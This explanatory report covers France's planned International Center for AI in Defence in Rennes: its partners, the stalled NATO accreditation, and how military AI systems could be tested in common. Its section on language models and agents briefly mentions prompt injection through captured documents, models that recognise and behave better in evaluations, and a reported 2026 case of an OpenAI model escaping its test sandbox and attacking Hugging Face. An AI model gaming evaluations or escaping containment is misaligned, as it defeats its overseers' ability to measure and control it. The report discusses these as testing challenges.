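# The International Center for AI in Defence in Rennes: France's plan, its partners and the dispute over military AI in Europe

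## What France announced and what remains to be agreed

The International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID) is a multinational body that France plans to open in Rennes, the capital of Brittany, in 2027. Its staff would help allied armed forces choose, test and use artificial intelligence (AI). They would also work on interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange data and work together. The centre's founding texts are not yet agreed, and its funding was undecided when France announced the plan. The countries that want to take part have declared an intention to join but have not committed to doing so.

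France presented the plan on 12 November 2026. The Ministry of the Armed Forces had called a briefing for that day with Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, deputy director of AMIAD, the ministry's defence AI agency. Sébastien was to set out the centre's missions, objectives and next steps, according to EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026), which summarises the ministry's notice and reports by Reuters and Euronews. That evening, Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partner nations* (2026) reported that the ministry wanted NATO to recognise the centre. French officials had first designed it as a NATO body, but went ahead on their own after the alliance stopped creating new centres.

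The founding conference took place a week later, in Rennes, on 19 and 20 November. The ministry said that Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden "officially announced their intention to join" there. The Turkish news agency Anadolu quoted that sentence in a report that The Express Tribune published as *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). The headline goes further than the ministry's statement, because the four countries have not joined anything so far. The ministry added that "like-minded nations" could still join and that the next step was to draft the founding texts with the participating countries.

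Anadolu dated the ministry's statement to Monday 23 November, but it must have been out earlier, because the German agency dpa-AFX reported it at 20:56 on Friday 20 November, in onvista's *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (2026). dpa-AFX counted five countries rather than Anadolu's four because it included France.

### What armed forces use AI for

*Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026), the fullest account of the plan, lists four military uses of AI: image analysis, work on intelligence data, decision support and logistics.

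Image analysis programs search drone or satellite pictures and mark what looks like a vehicle, a gun or a change since the last pass, so that a human analyst can start with the marked frames. Intelligence staff use similar tools to sort, translate and connect more reports and intercepted messages than any team could read in full. Decision support systems combine this information into one picture of the battlefield, and the more ambitious ones propose courses of action to a commander. Logistics tools work out how much fuel and ammunition a unit will need, which parts will fail and which road a convoy should take. Use of these systems has grown since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to a Reuters report summarised by EconoTimes. European forces get much of the software from American companies such as Palantir, and ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank,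 describes American dominance in the AI industry and the military use of AI.

France already has examples across most of this range. Since early 2025, all of the ministry's civilian and military staff have had GenIAl.intradef, a generative AI platform for everyday office work (Ministère des Armées, 2025). The ministry's partnership with the French company Mistral AI covers drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and work on a robotic combat unit, according to *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, an interview with AMIAD's technical deputy director, Alain Droniou (Thierry, 2026). AMIAD is also involved in Arcadia, an AI-supported command system.

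AMIAD wants the robotic unit, Pendragon, to grow to 75 drones and ground robots that coordinate among themselves to reach a military objective. The agency also prepared demonstrations of automated identification and firing, pursuit of a drone in flight and acoustic detection for a ministerial visit to Brittany in June 2026 (Ministère des Armées, *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants*, 2026).

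The "AI" in the new centre's name therefore covers tools whose failures range from a clumsy draft contract that wastes a lawyer's time to a false identification, by a system that can open fire, that may kill someone. Le Monde Informatique's account of ICAID's mission does not limit the centre to one end of this range. The only practical work it connects with the project so far is at the less serious end. Eight teams, three of them foreign, met in Rennes from 12 to 14 November for a challenge on using military staff maps to improve logistics.

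### AMIAD builds systems, ICAID would not

Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced AMIAD (Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense) at the École Polytechnique on 8 March 2024. He compared it to the atomic energy commission that Charles de Gaulle founded in 1945. The agency was meant to let France master AI on its own terms, "pour ne pas dépendre des autres puissances" (so as not to depend on other powers), in the words of Lecornu's *Ordre du jour* (2024). Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer who had worked for large private companies in the field, became its director.

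The agency coordinates all the ministry's projects that involve AI and answers directly to the minister, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*. It planned to recruit 300 people by the end of 2026, and in October 2024 the Ministère des Armées (2024) said that the hundredth engineer was about to start, ahead of schedule. Research Professional News' *Amiad will house 300 technical and research staff* reported that Lecornu, when announcing the agency, put its budget at about €300 million a year, which is large by the standards of European defence research. From 2024 to 2030, that comes to roughly the €2 billion that the government had promised for defence AI as a whole. Rondepierre's hearing at the Assemblée nationale in January 2025 opened with the same total. Part of the money pays for Asgard, a supercomputer on which the ministry can train models with its own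 classified data.

ICAID's staff would work on methods and common reference standards for evaluating AI systems, deciding under what conditions to deploy them, and sharing lessons from their use between armies. They would also bring together an international community of specialists and monitor how the technology develops. The center will not itself develop AI services for armed forces, Le Monde Informatique reported.

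A hypothetical case shows how AMIAD and ICAID would divide the work. Suppose a French brigade wants software that finds artillery in drone footage. AMIAD would write or adapt the program, train it on Asgard and put it into service. ICAID's people would study how French, German and Polish officers can use the same method to measure how often such a program misses a gun or mistakes a tractor for one in different weather. If they agreed on a method, a Polish battery could judge for itself how reliable a target report from French software is.

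The two bodies complement each other on paper, but for now ICAID is very much AMIAD's project. AMIAD's deputy director was to present it to the press. The agency's director had spent the preceding months seeking support for it in European capitals with General Cyril Carcy, France's military representative to NATO, according to La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026). This is normal for a project at this stage, but the partners have yet to write the texts that will determine how far ICAID becomes their shared body rather than an international annex to a French agency.

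### Why Rennes

The choice of city follows from where AMIAD already is. The agency has its research arm at Palaiseau, south of Paris, on the campus of the École Polytechnique, and its technical hub at Bruz, just outside Rennes. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* notes that the procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement, also has its information site at Bruz, with particular expertise in cybersecurity. The programme for the June 2026 visit included the site's engineers' work on measuring how well missile seekers perform, and an electronic warfare centre with equipment to reproduce the jamming that troops meet in Ukraine and the Middle East. The International Center, which is meant to write methods for testing military AI, would therefore be near engineers who already test military hardware.

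The minister was also due to open a new AMIAD building at Bruz during that visit. A few kilometres away, at Saint-Jacques-de-la-Lande, the French cyber command moved into new premises that officials inaugurated in June 2025. The Ministère des Armées' *Cyberdéfense et innovation en région rennaise* (2019) already described Rennes as the country's reference centre for cyber defence.

Rennes also hosts European Cyber Week, a yearly gathering of the cyber and defence sector. The 2026 event ran from 16 to 19 November, and the ICAID conference began on its last day, which must have made it easier to bring in foreign delegations.

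### The numbers

The plan is for at least 34 civilian and military staff, of whom 17 would be French. That total is about a tenth of AMIAD's staffing target. A group of that size can write methods, run working groups and host exercises. It seems unlikely to test many systems by itself, so national agencies would presumably do most of the testing, using the centre's methods.

In the spring of 2026, when the project was still a NATO one and approval looked likely for early June, Defence24's *NATO chooses France for AI*, drawing on La Lettre, put the staff higher, at around 50. Both figures can be right, because 34 is a minimum. But that minimum is about a third below the earlier figure, and half of it depends on other countries sending people. If only the four that have declared themselves do so, each would have to fill four or five posts.

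Three different counts of countries have been reported, covering conference attendance, interest in the project and intention to join. Organisers expected representatives of 22 nations at the conference. Before it took place, six allied countries had shown interest in the project but none had made an official commitment, according to a 13 November report in Le Monde Informatique that did not name them. After the conference, the ministry named four countries that intend to join.

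The third count is two countries lower than the second, but the reports do not show that any country dropped out. The two may need longer to decide. In October La Lettre reported that Paris had won the backing of London, Berlin and Rome. Germany and Italy later declared their intention, but Britain did not. This does not establish that Britain withdrew, because London had backed a NATO centre that still needed the alliance's approval. A government can support the creation of such a centre without planning to send it staff or money, and it can also prefer the NATO version to the one now on offer. Poland and Sweden both declared their intention, although La Lettre's headline and summary mentioned only London, Berlin and Rome.

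### When the centre is supposed to open

*La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes* (Boero, 2026) gives 20 November 2026 as the date of the official launch and 2027 as the year the centre becomes operational. The launch is a diplomatic event on the second day of the conference, and no one has started work in Rennes as ICAID staff. Some headlines wrongly had the centre opening in November 2026. One was Cedar News' *Un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense ouvre ses portes* (2026), and the article below it gave 20 November as the opening day.

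Le Monde Informatique and Reuters both reported that the centre would open in summer 2027. The ministry's statement after the conference gave a target of "full operational capability in the course of 2027". In military usage, this means that a body has the staff, rules and means to do all its tasks, which normally happens some time after it opens. The two targets are consistent if the centre opens in the summer with part of its staff and fills the remaining posts by December, about six months later. The ministry may also have used the term loosely, to mean little more than "up and running". The safer reading for now is that France aims to open the centre in the summer and complete it by the end of the year, and that the second target is more likely to be missed.

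The participating countries are to formalise their commitments at a meeting in March 2027, before either date. That leaves roughly four months after the conference to negotiate the texts, then three to six more to recruit, send and house the people. In October, La Lettre still described a 2027 opening as subject to NATO approval by Christmas. Three weeks later, France had dropped that condition but still planned to open in 2027.

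### What a declaration of intent is worth

A declaration of intent to join an organisation later is a political statement, not consent to a treaty. A treaty binds a state only once that state has consented to it, most often by signature or ratification. Any of the four governments could therefore decide in February that the terms do not suit it and decline to join without breaking a rule, though this would be embarrassing and might lose it some French goodwill.

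In exceptional cases, a public promise can bind a state under international law without a treaty. In the best-known case, the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that French leaders' public promises to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere bound France because the leaders had meant to be bound. The declaration in Rennes is very different, because the four governments could hardly have meant to bind themselves to obligations that no text yet describes.

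Civilian institutions follow the same order of steps. Université Paris-Saclay's *A strategic Franco-British partnership to push forward artificial intelligence for science* describes an agreement between French universities and the University of Cambridge to cooperate on AI. They first signed a letter of intention, the stage ICAID's partners are at now, and left governance, deadlines and resources to a later memorandum of understanding.

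The declarations are still useful. They give the four countries a claim to a seat while the texts are in draft, when a seat is most valuable, and officials in Berlin or Warsaw can cite them when they ask their own ministries for posts and money. For France, they turn a national announcement into a project with named partners. But it would be premature to count the four as members before March 2027 at the earliest.

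### What is still open

The five countries must first agree on the founding texts, because nearly everything else depends on them. The ministry's statement used only the general term "founding texts", which could mean a treaty or a memorandum of understanding between defence ministries. A treaty would probably have to go through parliament in most of the five countries, while a memorandum is quicker to conclude and easier to leave. A summer opening more or less requires a memorandum.

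EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that funding was not final when France announced the centre. The sums are unlikely to be large for a staff of 34, and a ministry that plans to spend €300 million a year on AMIAD could cover them alone if necessary. It will be harder to settle how much influence each country's contribution brings. If France pays for the building and most of the running costs, it will expect a matching say in how the centre is run, and partners who pay only for their own officers may have little control over it.

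The centre's governance is also unsettled. The November conference was meant to clarify how the centre would work and who would run it, but afterwards the ministry announced that drafting would now begin. Open questions include who appoints the director, whether each country has one vote, and who sets the programme of work. These questions matter because half the minimum staff will be French and the site is next door to AMIAD. The partners will also need rules on sharing information. To compare how AI systems fail, armies have to show each other details of failures, and many of those details will be classified or belong to a manufacturer.

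France has left membership open to "like-minded nations", a phrase that nobody has defined. All five countries involved so far belong to both the European Union and NATO, but neither seems to be a requirement. British or American membership would change the centre's character considerably.

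## The French case for shared methods of testing military AI

Soldiers from different NATO countries often serve in the same formations. Italy, Poland and Sweden have all sent troops to the brigade that Canada leads in Latvia, and the headquarters of such a brigade puts reports from every contingent on one map. If one contingent's drone software marks a missile launcher at the edge of a forest, the guns within range may belong to another contingent. Its gunners must then decide whether to fire on an alert from software their own army did not choose and has never tested.

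The argument for ICAID starts from that decision. According to Le Monde Informatique's account of the project's purpose, allies can use each other's AI only if they can assess how it behaves, understand its limits and have enough confidence in its results. An army that cannot do this must either ignore an ally's alerts, and lose much of the benefit of fighting beside someone with better drones, or act on them without knowing how reliable they are, and eventually fire at a harmless vehicle such as a timber lorry.

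Each army could test every ally's software for itself, but the number of tests grows quickly. If five countries have one detector each and every country tests the other four's, they need 20 assessments. Twenty-two countries, the number that organisers expected at the Rennes conference, would need 462. With a method that everyone accepts, each country could test its own detector once and share the result, which would reduce those totals to 5 and 22. The real saving would be smaller, because a Swedish officer, for example, would still want to know how well an Italian system works in snow, though she could start from results she understands.

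Armies have relied on each other's equipment for decades without a special centre, so why should AI need one? Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability, only more room for human error and miscalculation. That seems right, and it strengthens the French case more than it weakens it. A gunner can question a human observer over the radio and knows roughly how the observer was trained, but a detector may send hundreds of alerts a day without explanation, and the gunner has no feel for when it tends to be wrong.

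### What the centre's staff would do

In a statement that The Express Tribune carried, the ministry describes ICAID's first job as building an "international community of interest". Its members would exchange operational feedback so that AI tools fit what troops need. An army that has used a detector all winter knows things that sales brochures leave out, such as how the software performs in fog and how many false alarms it takes before operators stop checking its alerts.

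France's most extensive experience so far comes from office work. The GenIAl platform, which staff use for translation, summaries and administrative tasks, has reached more than 100,000 users, according to RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school. Partners planning something similar could learn which tasks people actually use it for, which mistakes they catch and how to collect reports of them, little of which is secret. But the number of users doesn't show how often the summaries are right, and it wouldn't help anyone judge a targeting system. The exchange would also be lopsided at first because adoption of military AI is uneven across NATO's European members, according to ICDS.

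The second task is to write common evaluation methods and *référentiels*, reference documents that set definitions, procedures and criteria. Small differences in definition can make two scores incomparable. Suppose a launcher is half hidden under a camouflage net and the software marks only the visible half. If French testers count that as a detection and German testers count it as a miss, the same program will get a better score in France.

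ICAID's remit also covers how armies design, buy and deploy AI. It could advise buyers to insist on contracts that let the army test the product on its own data, require the supplier to announce every update, and give investigators access to the logs after an accident. A small country that buys one such system every few years has little chance to learn this by trial and error. But the advice would help only where national procurement agencies followed it, and the published plans don't require them to.

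Finally, the staff would try to anticipate new technology, which is difficult for a team of 34. AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, discussed this kind of planning in *Bertrand Rondepierre*, an interview with his own ministry, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. He said that nobody knows what AI will run on the aircraft carrier France expects in 2038, so there is little point in specifying its algorithms now. Planners can still work out how the crew will use AI and design the ship's architecture so that it is not obsolete on arrival. ICAID's methods would also need to outlast particular models, because a test procedure written around one model of 2027 would be out of date before most partners had adopted it.

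The ministry's stated aim is to "accelerate AI readiness in support of operations", and EconoTimes reported that Rondepierre also spoke of faster mastery and adoption alongside allies. Testing can serve that aim, since a commander will use a tool sooner if she knows when to distrust it. It can also delay adoption, because good tests take months and some end with advice not to deploy. The partners have not said whether the centre could publish such a finding about a member's system, and a body whose success depends on faster adoption will have some reason not to look for one.

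### How to evaluate a military AI system

To test a program that looks for truck-mounted missile launchers in drone images, for example, testers first write down the task and the conditions of use: which vehicles, which camera, what altitude, what season and landscape, and what happens after an alert. Many more false alarms are acceptable in a program that helps an analyst decide where to look first than in one that sends coordinates directly to an artillery battery. Without this description, a system can hardly fail a test, because nobody has said what it should be able to do.

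Next, testers assemble test images that the developers have never used. A drone takes thousands of nearly identical frames on one flight, and if some go into the training data and others into the test, the program will mostly be recognising scenes from its training. Testers therefore use the images from each flight for either training or testing, but not both. They also include objects that resemble launchers, such as cranes, fuel tankers and timber lorries, and have more than one analyst label each image, because people also disagree about blurred shapes.

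The testers then count misses, where the program fails to mark a launcher, separately from false alarms, where it marks something else. Most detectors give each object a confidence score, and the operator sets the level above which the software raises an alert. Lowering that level finds more launchers but produces more false alarms, so a single figure for "accuracy" means little unless the testers also state the setting. They should also check that the scores match how often the alerts are correct. About 80% of alerts with a score of 80% should be correct.

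After these easier tests, testers try to make the program fail. Military evaluation differs most from civilian evaluation at this stage, because an enemy will also be trying to make the program fail. Rondepierre told his ministry that a drone in Ukraine flies in a totally jammed environment, and that armies must be able to fight with their electronics degraded. Kunertova considers control of the electromagnetic spectrum a condition of victory in what she calls algorithmic warfare. Jamming may break up the video or disrupt satellite navigation, in which case the software can identify a launcher correctly but report it in the wrong place. Testers therefore have to degrade the signals as well as the pictures. The engineers near Rennes already have equipment that reproduces battlefield jamming.

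Military AI needs separate tests against deception, using inflatable decoys, nets and paint patterns. It also needs tests on unfamiliar ground, because a program trained on the open fields of southern Ukraine may do badly in a Swedish forest in February. Rondepierre says in AASSDN's *Innovation AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* that the hardware must also work in dust and mud and under shocks.

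The final report should give separate results for each condition, because an average over summer and winter doesn't describe performance in either season. It should also specify when operators should not use the system. The results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. An update that improves detection at night may weaken it in snow, so testers repeat the whole series after an update, including the tests on images withheld from the developers. Unchanged software also needs retesting from time to time, because the enemy will have changed its vehicles and camouflage.

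France already has specialists who know how to test military AI, but it lacks an agreement with other armies to test it in the same way. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *AI Action Summit* lists a round table on evaluating and qualifying AI models among the ministry's military talks at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The moderator came from AMIAD, and the three speakers came from French organisations (the defence company Thales, the research institute IRT SystemX and a start-up).

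### Why an ally cannot simply use the national test score

Suppose the detector finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of images without one. These figures are illustrative. The national testers use 10,000 images, half of which show a launcher. An ally then runs the same detector on 10,000 images from a patrol, only 50 of which show a launcher.

| | National test | Ally's patrol |
|---|---|---|
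| Images with a launcher | 5,000 | 50 |
| Images without a launcher | 5,000 | 9,950 |
| Correct alerts | 4,750 | about 47 |
| False alerts | 100 | 199 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | about 98% | about 19% |

In both columns, the program finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other images. But on patrol nearly all the images, 9,950 of them, show no launcher, so the 2% error rate produces about 199 false alerts, roughly four times the number of launchers. An ally who has heard only that 98% of the alerts are right, and who trusts each alert on patrol, will be wrong about four times in five.

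The detector may still be worth having. An analyst who checks its 246 alerts, instead of looking through 10,000 pictures, will find about 47 of the 50 launchers. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a French officer who has led NATO's Allied Command Transformation, expects AI to save people time on laborious tasks and to help with decisions, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Defence AI*. This detector would save analysts a lot of time, but it would be far too unreliable to serve as the sole basis for a decision to fire.

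For nine in ten alerts on that patrol to be correct, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%. The national test is too small to demonstrate such a rate. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on the 5,000 images without launchers, the testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.06%. Even that assumes the 5,000 images are unrelated, rather than long runs of frames from a few flights.

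The easier way to improve the odds is to have an ally's detector check every alert. If it has the same error rates as the first and the two make their mistakes independently, about 92% of the alerts on which both agree will be correct, though the pair will miss two or three more launchers than one detector alone. But if both were trained on the same photographs, they will probably mistake the same timber lorry for a launcher. In the worst case, the second detector adds nothing and the share of correct alerts stays at 19%. An officer who sees that both have flagged the same symbol cannot tell from this whether their mistakes are independent.

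Before relying on another country's score, an allied officer needs to know both error rates, the alert level used, and how the number of launchers in the test compares with the number she can expect in her own sector. She also needs to know what the other images showed, since an empty field is much easier to tell from a launcher than a crane is. The report should list the camera, altitude, season, terrain and software version and say, in general terms, where the training data came from. She should also ask whether a person checks each alert before it leaves the other country's headquarters. All this would fit on a form of two or three pages, and if every army used the same form, her staff could learn to read it once.

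### Language models and agents are harder to test

Whether a picture shows a launcher has a definite answer, but many of the newer military tools produce text, for which there is often no single right answer. A language model's summary of forty intercepted messages can be true in every sentence and still omit the one message that mattered. Experts have to grade such work, which is slow, and they do not always agree. The same model may also answer differently when a user rephrases a question, so testers have to ask it many times and in many ways. An enemy can also plant instructions in a document that he expects to be captured, and the model may follow them when it reads the file.

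A more awkward problem is that some models can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use well above chance, though less reliably than people could. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will be too high, and adding more questions of the same type will not correct it. The remedy is to make tests resemble real work as closely as possible. For an army, that means using real staff papers and networks, which it is least willing to share.

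Agents, which carry out a series of actions instead of giving one answer, pose a further problem because their errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and it never corrects itself. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks, not just single steps. They also have to contain the agent during the test. In 2026 an OpenAI model got round the restrictions of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to ICTjournal's *Le test de piratage par IA d'OpenAI dérape et inquiète les responsables* (2026). Several experts warned against overstating the incident, but the partners in a multinational centre that tests agents will still have to agree on whose network the agents run on and who is responsible for any damage if one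 gets out.

This matters to ICAID from the start, because the partners are most likely to have language models in common. Testing methods that cover only image detectors would leave out the tools that French forces use for contracts and naval planning.

### What NATO standards cover

NATO was working on interoperability long before AI. Its members conclude standardisation agreements, known as STANAGs, to use the same procedures or formats. One of them, for video from drones and aircraft, specifies how to encode the pictures and attach data such as the time, the aircraft's position and the point on the ground at which the camera is pointed, so a German ground station can play French video and place it correctly on a map. Other agreements cover tactical radio messages and still images. Engineers from across the alliance also meet each year at Bydgoszcz in Poland to connect their systems and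 find out what does not work.

These standards allow messages to pass intact between systems, which is a precondition for everything ICAID wants to do, but they do not establish how reliable an AI result is. A French program can send "missile launcher, confidence 0.9" in the correct format, and a Polish system can display it, while the two armies interpret 0.9 differently. For one army, it may mean that nine out of ten such alerts are correct, while for the other it may be a raw output that nobody has checked against real cases.

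Intelligence officers solved a similar problem for human sources long ago. They grade each report with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information, and an officer from any NATO country knows what "B2" means. The grades are rough and people misuse them, but they stay attached to the report. AI confidence scores have no such shared meaning. Giving them one would be a realistic first project for a staff of 34, and probably a more realistic one than developing a complete theory of trustworthy military AI.

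A number of principles for trustworthy AI already exist. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 reaffirms six: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Under the reliability principle, each application should have a well-defined use, and its developers and users should test it for that use throughout its life. According to Defense Tech Insights' *No, NATO did not quietly publish an AI doctrine today* (2025), the strategy was still the alliance's governing text on AI in November 2025, and it falls short of a doctrine that would turn strategy into operational practice. It does not specify how many images a tester should use or how many false alarms are too many.

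The EU's AI Act sets no common testing rules for military AI because it exempts systems for exclusively military use. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy defence AI in 2025, but the paper does not oblige any army to test in a particular way.

The shared principles also have less American support than they used to. ICDS writes that European governments assumed the weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with the principles, but that the Trump administration, in its second term, has put speed first and set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. An American supplier may still test its products thoroughly, but a European buyer can no longer assume that it tests them against the agreed principles, so the buyer has a stronger reason to want its own means of checking. This is perhaps the best recent argument for France's proposal,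 and it would hold even if Europe kept buying American software indefinitely.

ICAID could also create more work for its members if it wrote its own test methods without regard to NATO or the EU. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* observes that NATO puts interoperability first while the EU puts technological sovereignty first, and it sees the main danger in the two drifting apart unmanaged. If the centre added a third set of methods, most of its likely members would have to satisfy all three, and paperwork would replace the duplicate assessments that a common method was supposed to eliminate. To avoid this, the staff would have to write methods that NATO could adopt unchanged, whatever the centre's eventual formal relationship with the alliance.

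### The Rennes challenge

Le Monde Informatique presents the November challenge on staff maps and logistics as a first concrete example of the centre's approach, meant to try different technologies on a real operational problem. Its report appeared on the second of the challenge's three days, before there were any results, and the organisers do not seem to have published any since.

The subject was a good choice for a first attempt. Maps are much less sensitive than targeting images, and every army needs to send fuel and ammunition down the right road. Mistakes are also easy to recognise, whatever the country, such as when a program takes a farm track for a paved road or overlooks the weight limit on a bridge.

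A challenge of this kind is mainly a competition between solutions, and it becomes an evaluation only if the organisers fix the scoring beforehand and keep some maps hidden from the teams. For ICAID, the ranking of the teams would matter less than how the judges arrived at it. If they recorded which kinds of map each approach failed on, and whether a program that did well on French maps also managed Polish ones, France would have a small worked example to show its partners in March. If they only picked a winner from a set of demonstrations, the three-day event produced nothing that a common method could build on.

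### Would armies share enough?

Armies keep secret much of what a joint evaluation seems to require. Test images reveal what a country's sensors can detect. A model trained on classified data may reveal some of that data to a persistent user. A precise list of the conditions in which a detector fails is almost a set of instructions for fooling it, and the manufacturer will not want competitors to see the list either.

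When asked how France compares with other countries, Rondepierre told his ministry that every nation talks about AI "without ever saying too much about it", and that what they say does not always match reality. His agency uses the Asgard supercomputer to keep sensitive data under French control, and Poland and Sweden are probably no more open than France.

The best reply is that countries can share a test method without sharing their data. French testers at Bruz and Polish testers in Poland can each use their own country's images and record the results on the same form. In the launcher example, nearly everything an ally needs to know is a number or a short description, which can be shared without handing over any images or models. The weakness is that the ally has to trust what is on the form, and a ministry that has just spent €50 million on a detector has some incentive to test it on easy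 images. Common rules for choosing the images and an observer from another member country would help, but the plans published so far do not give ICAID any power to inspect.

When partners trust each other less, they can send the software to the data. German testers could run a French detector on German images, using a sealed German computer, and send back only the scores. France would never see the images, and Germany would receive the program in a form that it could run but not easily reverse-engineer. Repeated tests can reveal a little about the images through the scores, so Germany would have to limit the number of attempts. The procedure is slow and needs lawyers, but it allows testing on data that the owner would never release.

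Partners could also create data they are all willing to share, by filming their own vehicles and decoys at a joint exercise or by generating artificial images. This option is the cheapest but also the least convincing, because a system that recognises a Leopard tank on a training ground in Lower Saxony may not recognise a Russian launcher in a wood. Such data would be most useful for checking that two countries apply the method in the same way, since both should get the same result.

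Reports of failure are the hardest to share. Armies could exchange them in general terms, without naming the product or the unit. They could report, for example, that detectors trained on summer images tend to miss vehicles in snow. That would still be very useful to a country about to buy a detector. But the more general the lesson, the less it helps an officer assess a specific alert from an ally's system.

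The objection therefore applies more to some parts of the plan than to others. Common definitions, a standard test report and advice on contracts require few secrets, and the partners could start on them as soon as the staff arrive. Pooling operational experience requires candour about failures, and countries will probably do little of it for years outside small groups that already trust each other. France will host the centre and has the most systems in use among those likely to be discussed. It could do more than any other country to change this by circulating an unfavourable test result for one of its own systems.

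## Why the centre starts without NATO accreditation

France first planned ICAID as a NATO Centre of Excellence, an expert body owned and funded by one or more countries, outside the alliance's command structure. Accreditation is the allies' formal recognition that a centre meets their criteria. In July 2026 there were 30 accredited centres, on subjects from military medicine to mountain warfare, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2026). None specialises in AI, so France was offering to fill a gap.

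### How a centre becomes accredited

To set up an accredited centre, a NATO country first makes a formal offer to the chairman of the Military Committee, the body in which the allies' chiefs of defence meet. The country can choose a subject from a list endorsed by the committee or propose its own, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026). The committee takes advice from Allied Command Transformation, the command in Norfolk, Virginia, that coordinates the centres. If the committee accepts the offer, it tells the command to develop the project.

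The host country, which NATO calls the framework nation, works out the concept, provides the premises and looks for partners. Sponsoring nations contribute money and send staff, whose salaries they pay. Contributing nations give more limited help. These countries negotiate two agreements, as NATO Allied Command Transformation explains on its website. An operational memorandum governs relations between the centre and the participating countries, and a functional memorandum governs the centre's relations with NATO.

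If the centre has no premises yet, the host sets them up before accreditation. A team from Norfolk then visits and checks the centre against NATO's criteria. The centre must have real experts, open its activities to all allies and offer something that NATO does not already have. Finally, the Military Committee must endorse the accreditation and the North Atlantic Council must approve it. All 32 allies sit on the Council and decide by consensus, so any one of them can hold up the approval.

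The command's internal rules divide this procedure into nine formal steps. The command also reassesses existing centres and can find that one no longer meets the criteria. It carried out eleven such assessments in 2025, and at that pace it would reassess each centre about every three years.

### What accreditation would add

NATO accreditation would change little about how ICAID is funded or controlled. It would bring no regular money, because the sponsoring nations pay for an accredited centre's buildings, operations and maintenance, and NATO's common funds are available only in exceptional cases. Nor would it put NATO in charge. The alliance's commands can send a centre requests for support and expect them to be given priority, but a steering committee controlled by the sponsoring nations decides whether to accept them.

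The legal difference is larger, because the Council may grant an accredited centre international status under the Paris Protocol, a 1952 agreement on allied military headquarters. That status can give a centre tax exemptions and the legal right to sign contracts in its own name. Without it, the French ministry would presumably have to rent offices and hire civilians on ICAID's behalf, unless the founding texts created a separate legal body. Foreign officers are less of a problem, because NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement already covers troops one ally posts to another's territory.

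Without accreditation, ICAID would lose little access to information at first. NATO sends its requests to the centres through a portal that holds only unclassified material, and staff of allied defence ministries can apply for individual accounts on it. Access to classified work would be harder to arrange.

The main disadvantage of starting without accreditation is less influence over NATO publications. In 2025 the accredited centres trained nearly 20,000 people and served as custodians of 42 allied doctrine publications, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-accredited Centres of Excellence Bring Expertise to NATO Headquarters* (2026). A custodian manages the drafting and revision of a text that all allies are supposed to use. An accredited AI centre could have become custodian of a publication on testing AI systems. ICAID will instead have to write its method first and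 then find a national delegation to present it to the right NATO committee. That is a handicap for a centre whose main product is a common method, though France and its four prospective partners all have such delegations.

### The project from May to November 2026

The first public sign of success came in May, when Defence24 reported that Rennes had been selected to host NATO's AI centre, which would support training, doctrine, interoperability and experimentation. It expected the member countries to give formal approval in early June.

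That approval would probably have been acceptance of France's offer, an early step in the procedure. It could hardly have been accreditation, because in May the project had neither signed memoranda nor premises for a team from Norfolk to inspect. NATO chose Toulouse for the previous French centre, which covers space, in early 2021 and accredited it in 2023. So even if everything had gone well in June, ICAID would probably have opened in 2027 without accreditation and received it later.

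June passed without an announcement of approval. By 22 October the target date had moved to Christmas, according to La Lettre's *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin pour le centre* (2026). Britain, Germany and Italy backed the project by then, but the English version of the report also mentioned early American resistance.

European support was therefore growing while the NATO procedure made no progress. France went ahead alone three weeks later, but Le Monde Informatique reported that the country still wanted accreditation in the longer run (*à terme*).

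### What is known about the pause

EconoTimes, summarising Euronews, reported that NATO stopped creating new centres while it reviewed its policy. Neither account gives a starting date or names a country that asked for the pause, and NATO does not seem to have published anything about it.

The dates of the press reports help a little in working out when the pause began. On 22 October La Lettre still considered approval by Christmas possible, but by 12 November the pause was the reason for going ahead alone. Either NATO imposed the pause between those dates, or it was already in force and French officials hoped for an exception. The missed date in June fits the second explanation better, though projects miss dates for many reasons. The number of centres does not help date the pause. Cowan (2025), in *NATO Centres of Excellence trying to adapt to turbulent times*, counted 30 in March 2025,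 the same number as in July 2026, but new centres are rare enough that sixteen months without one would be unremarkable.

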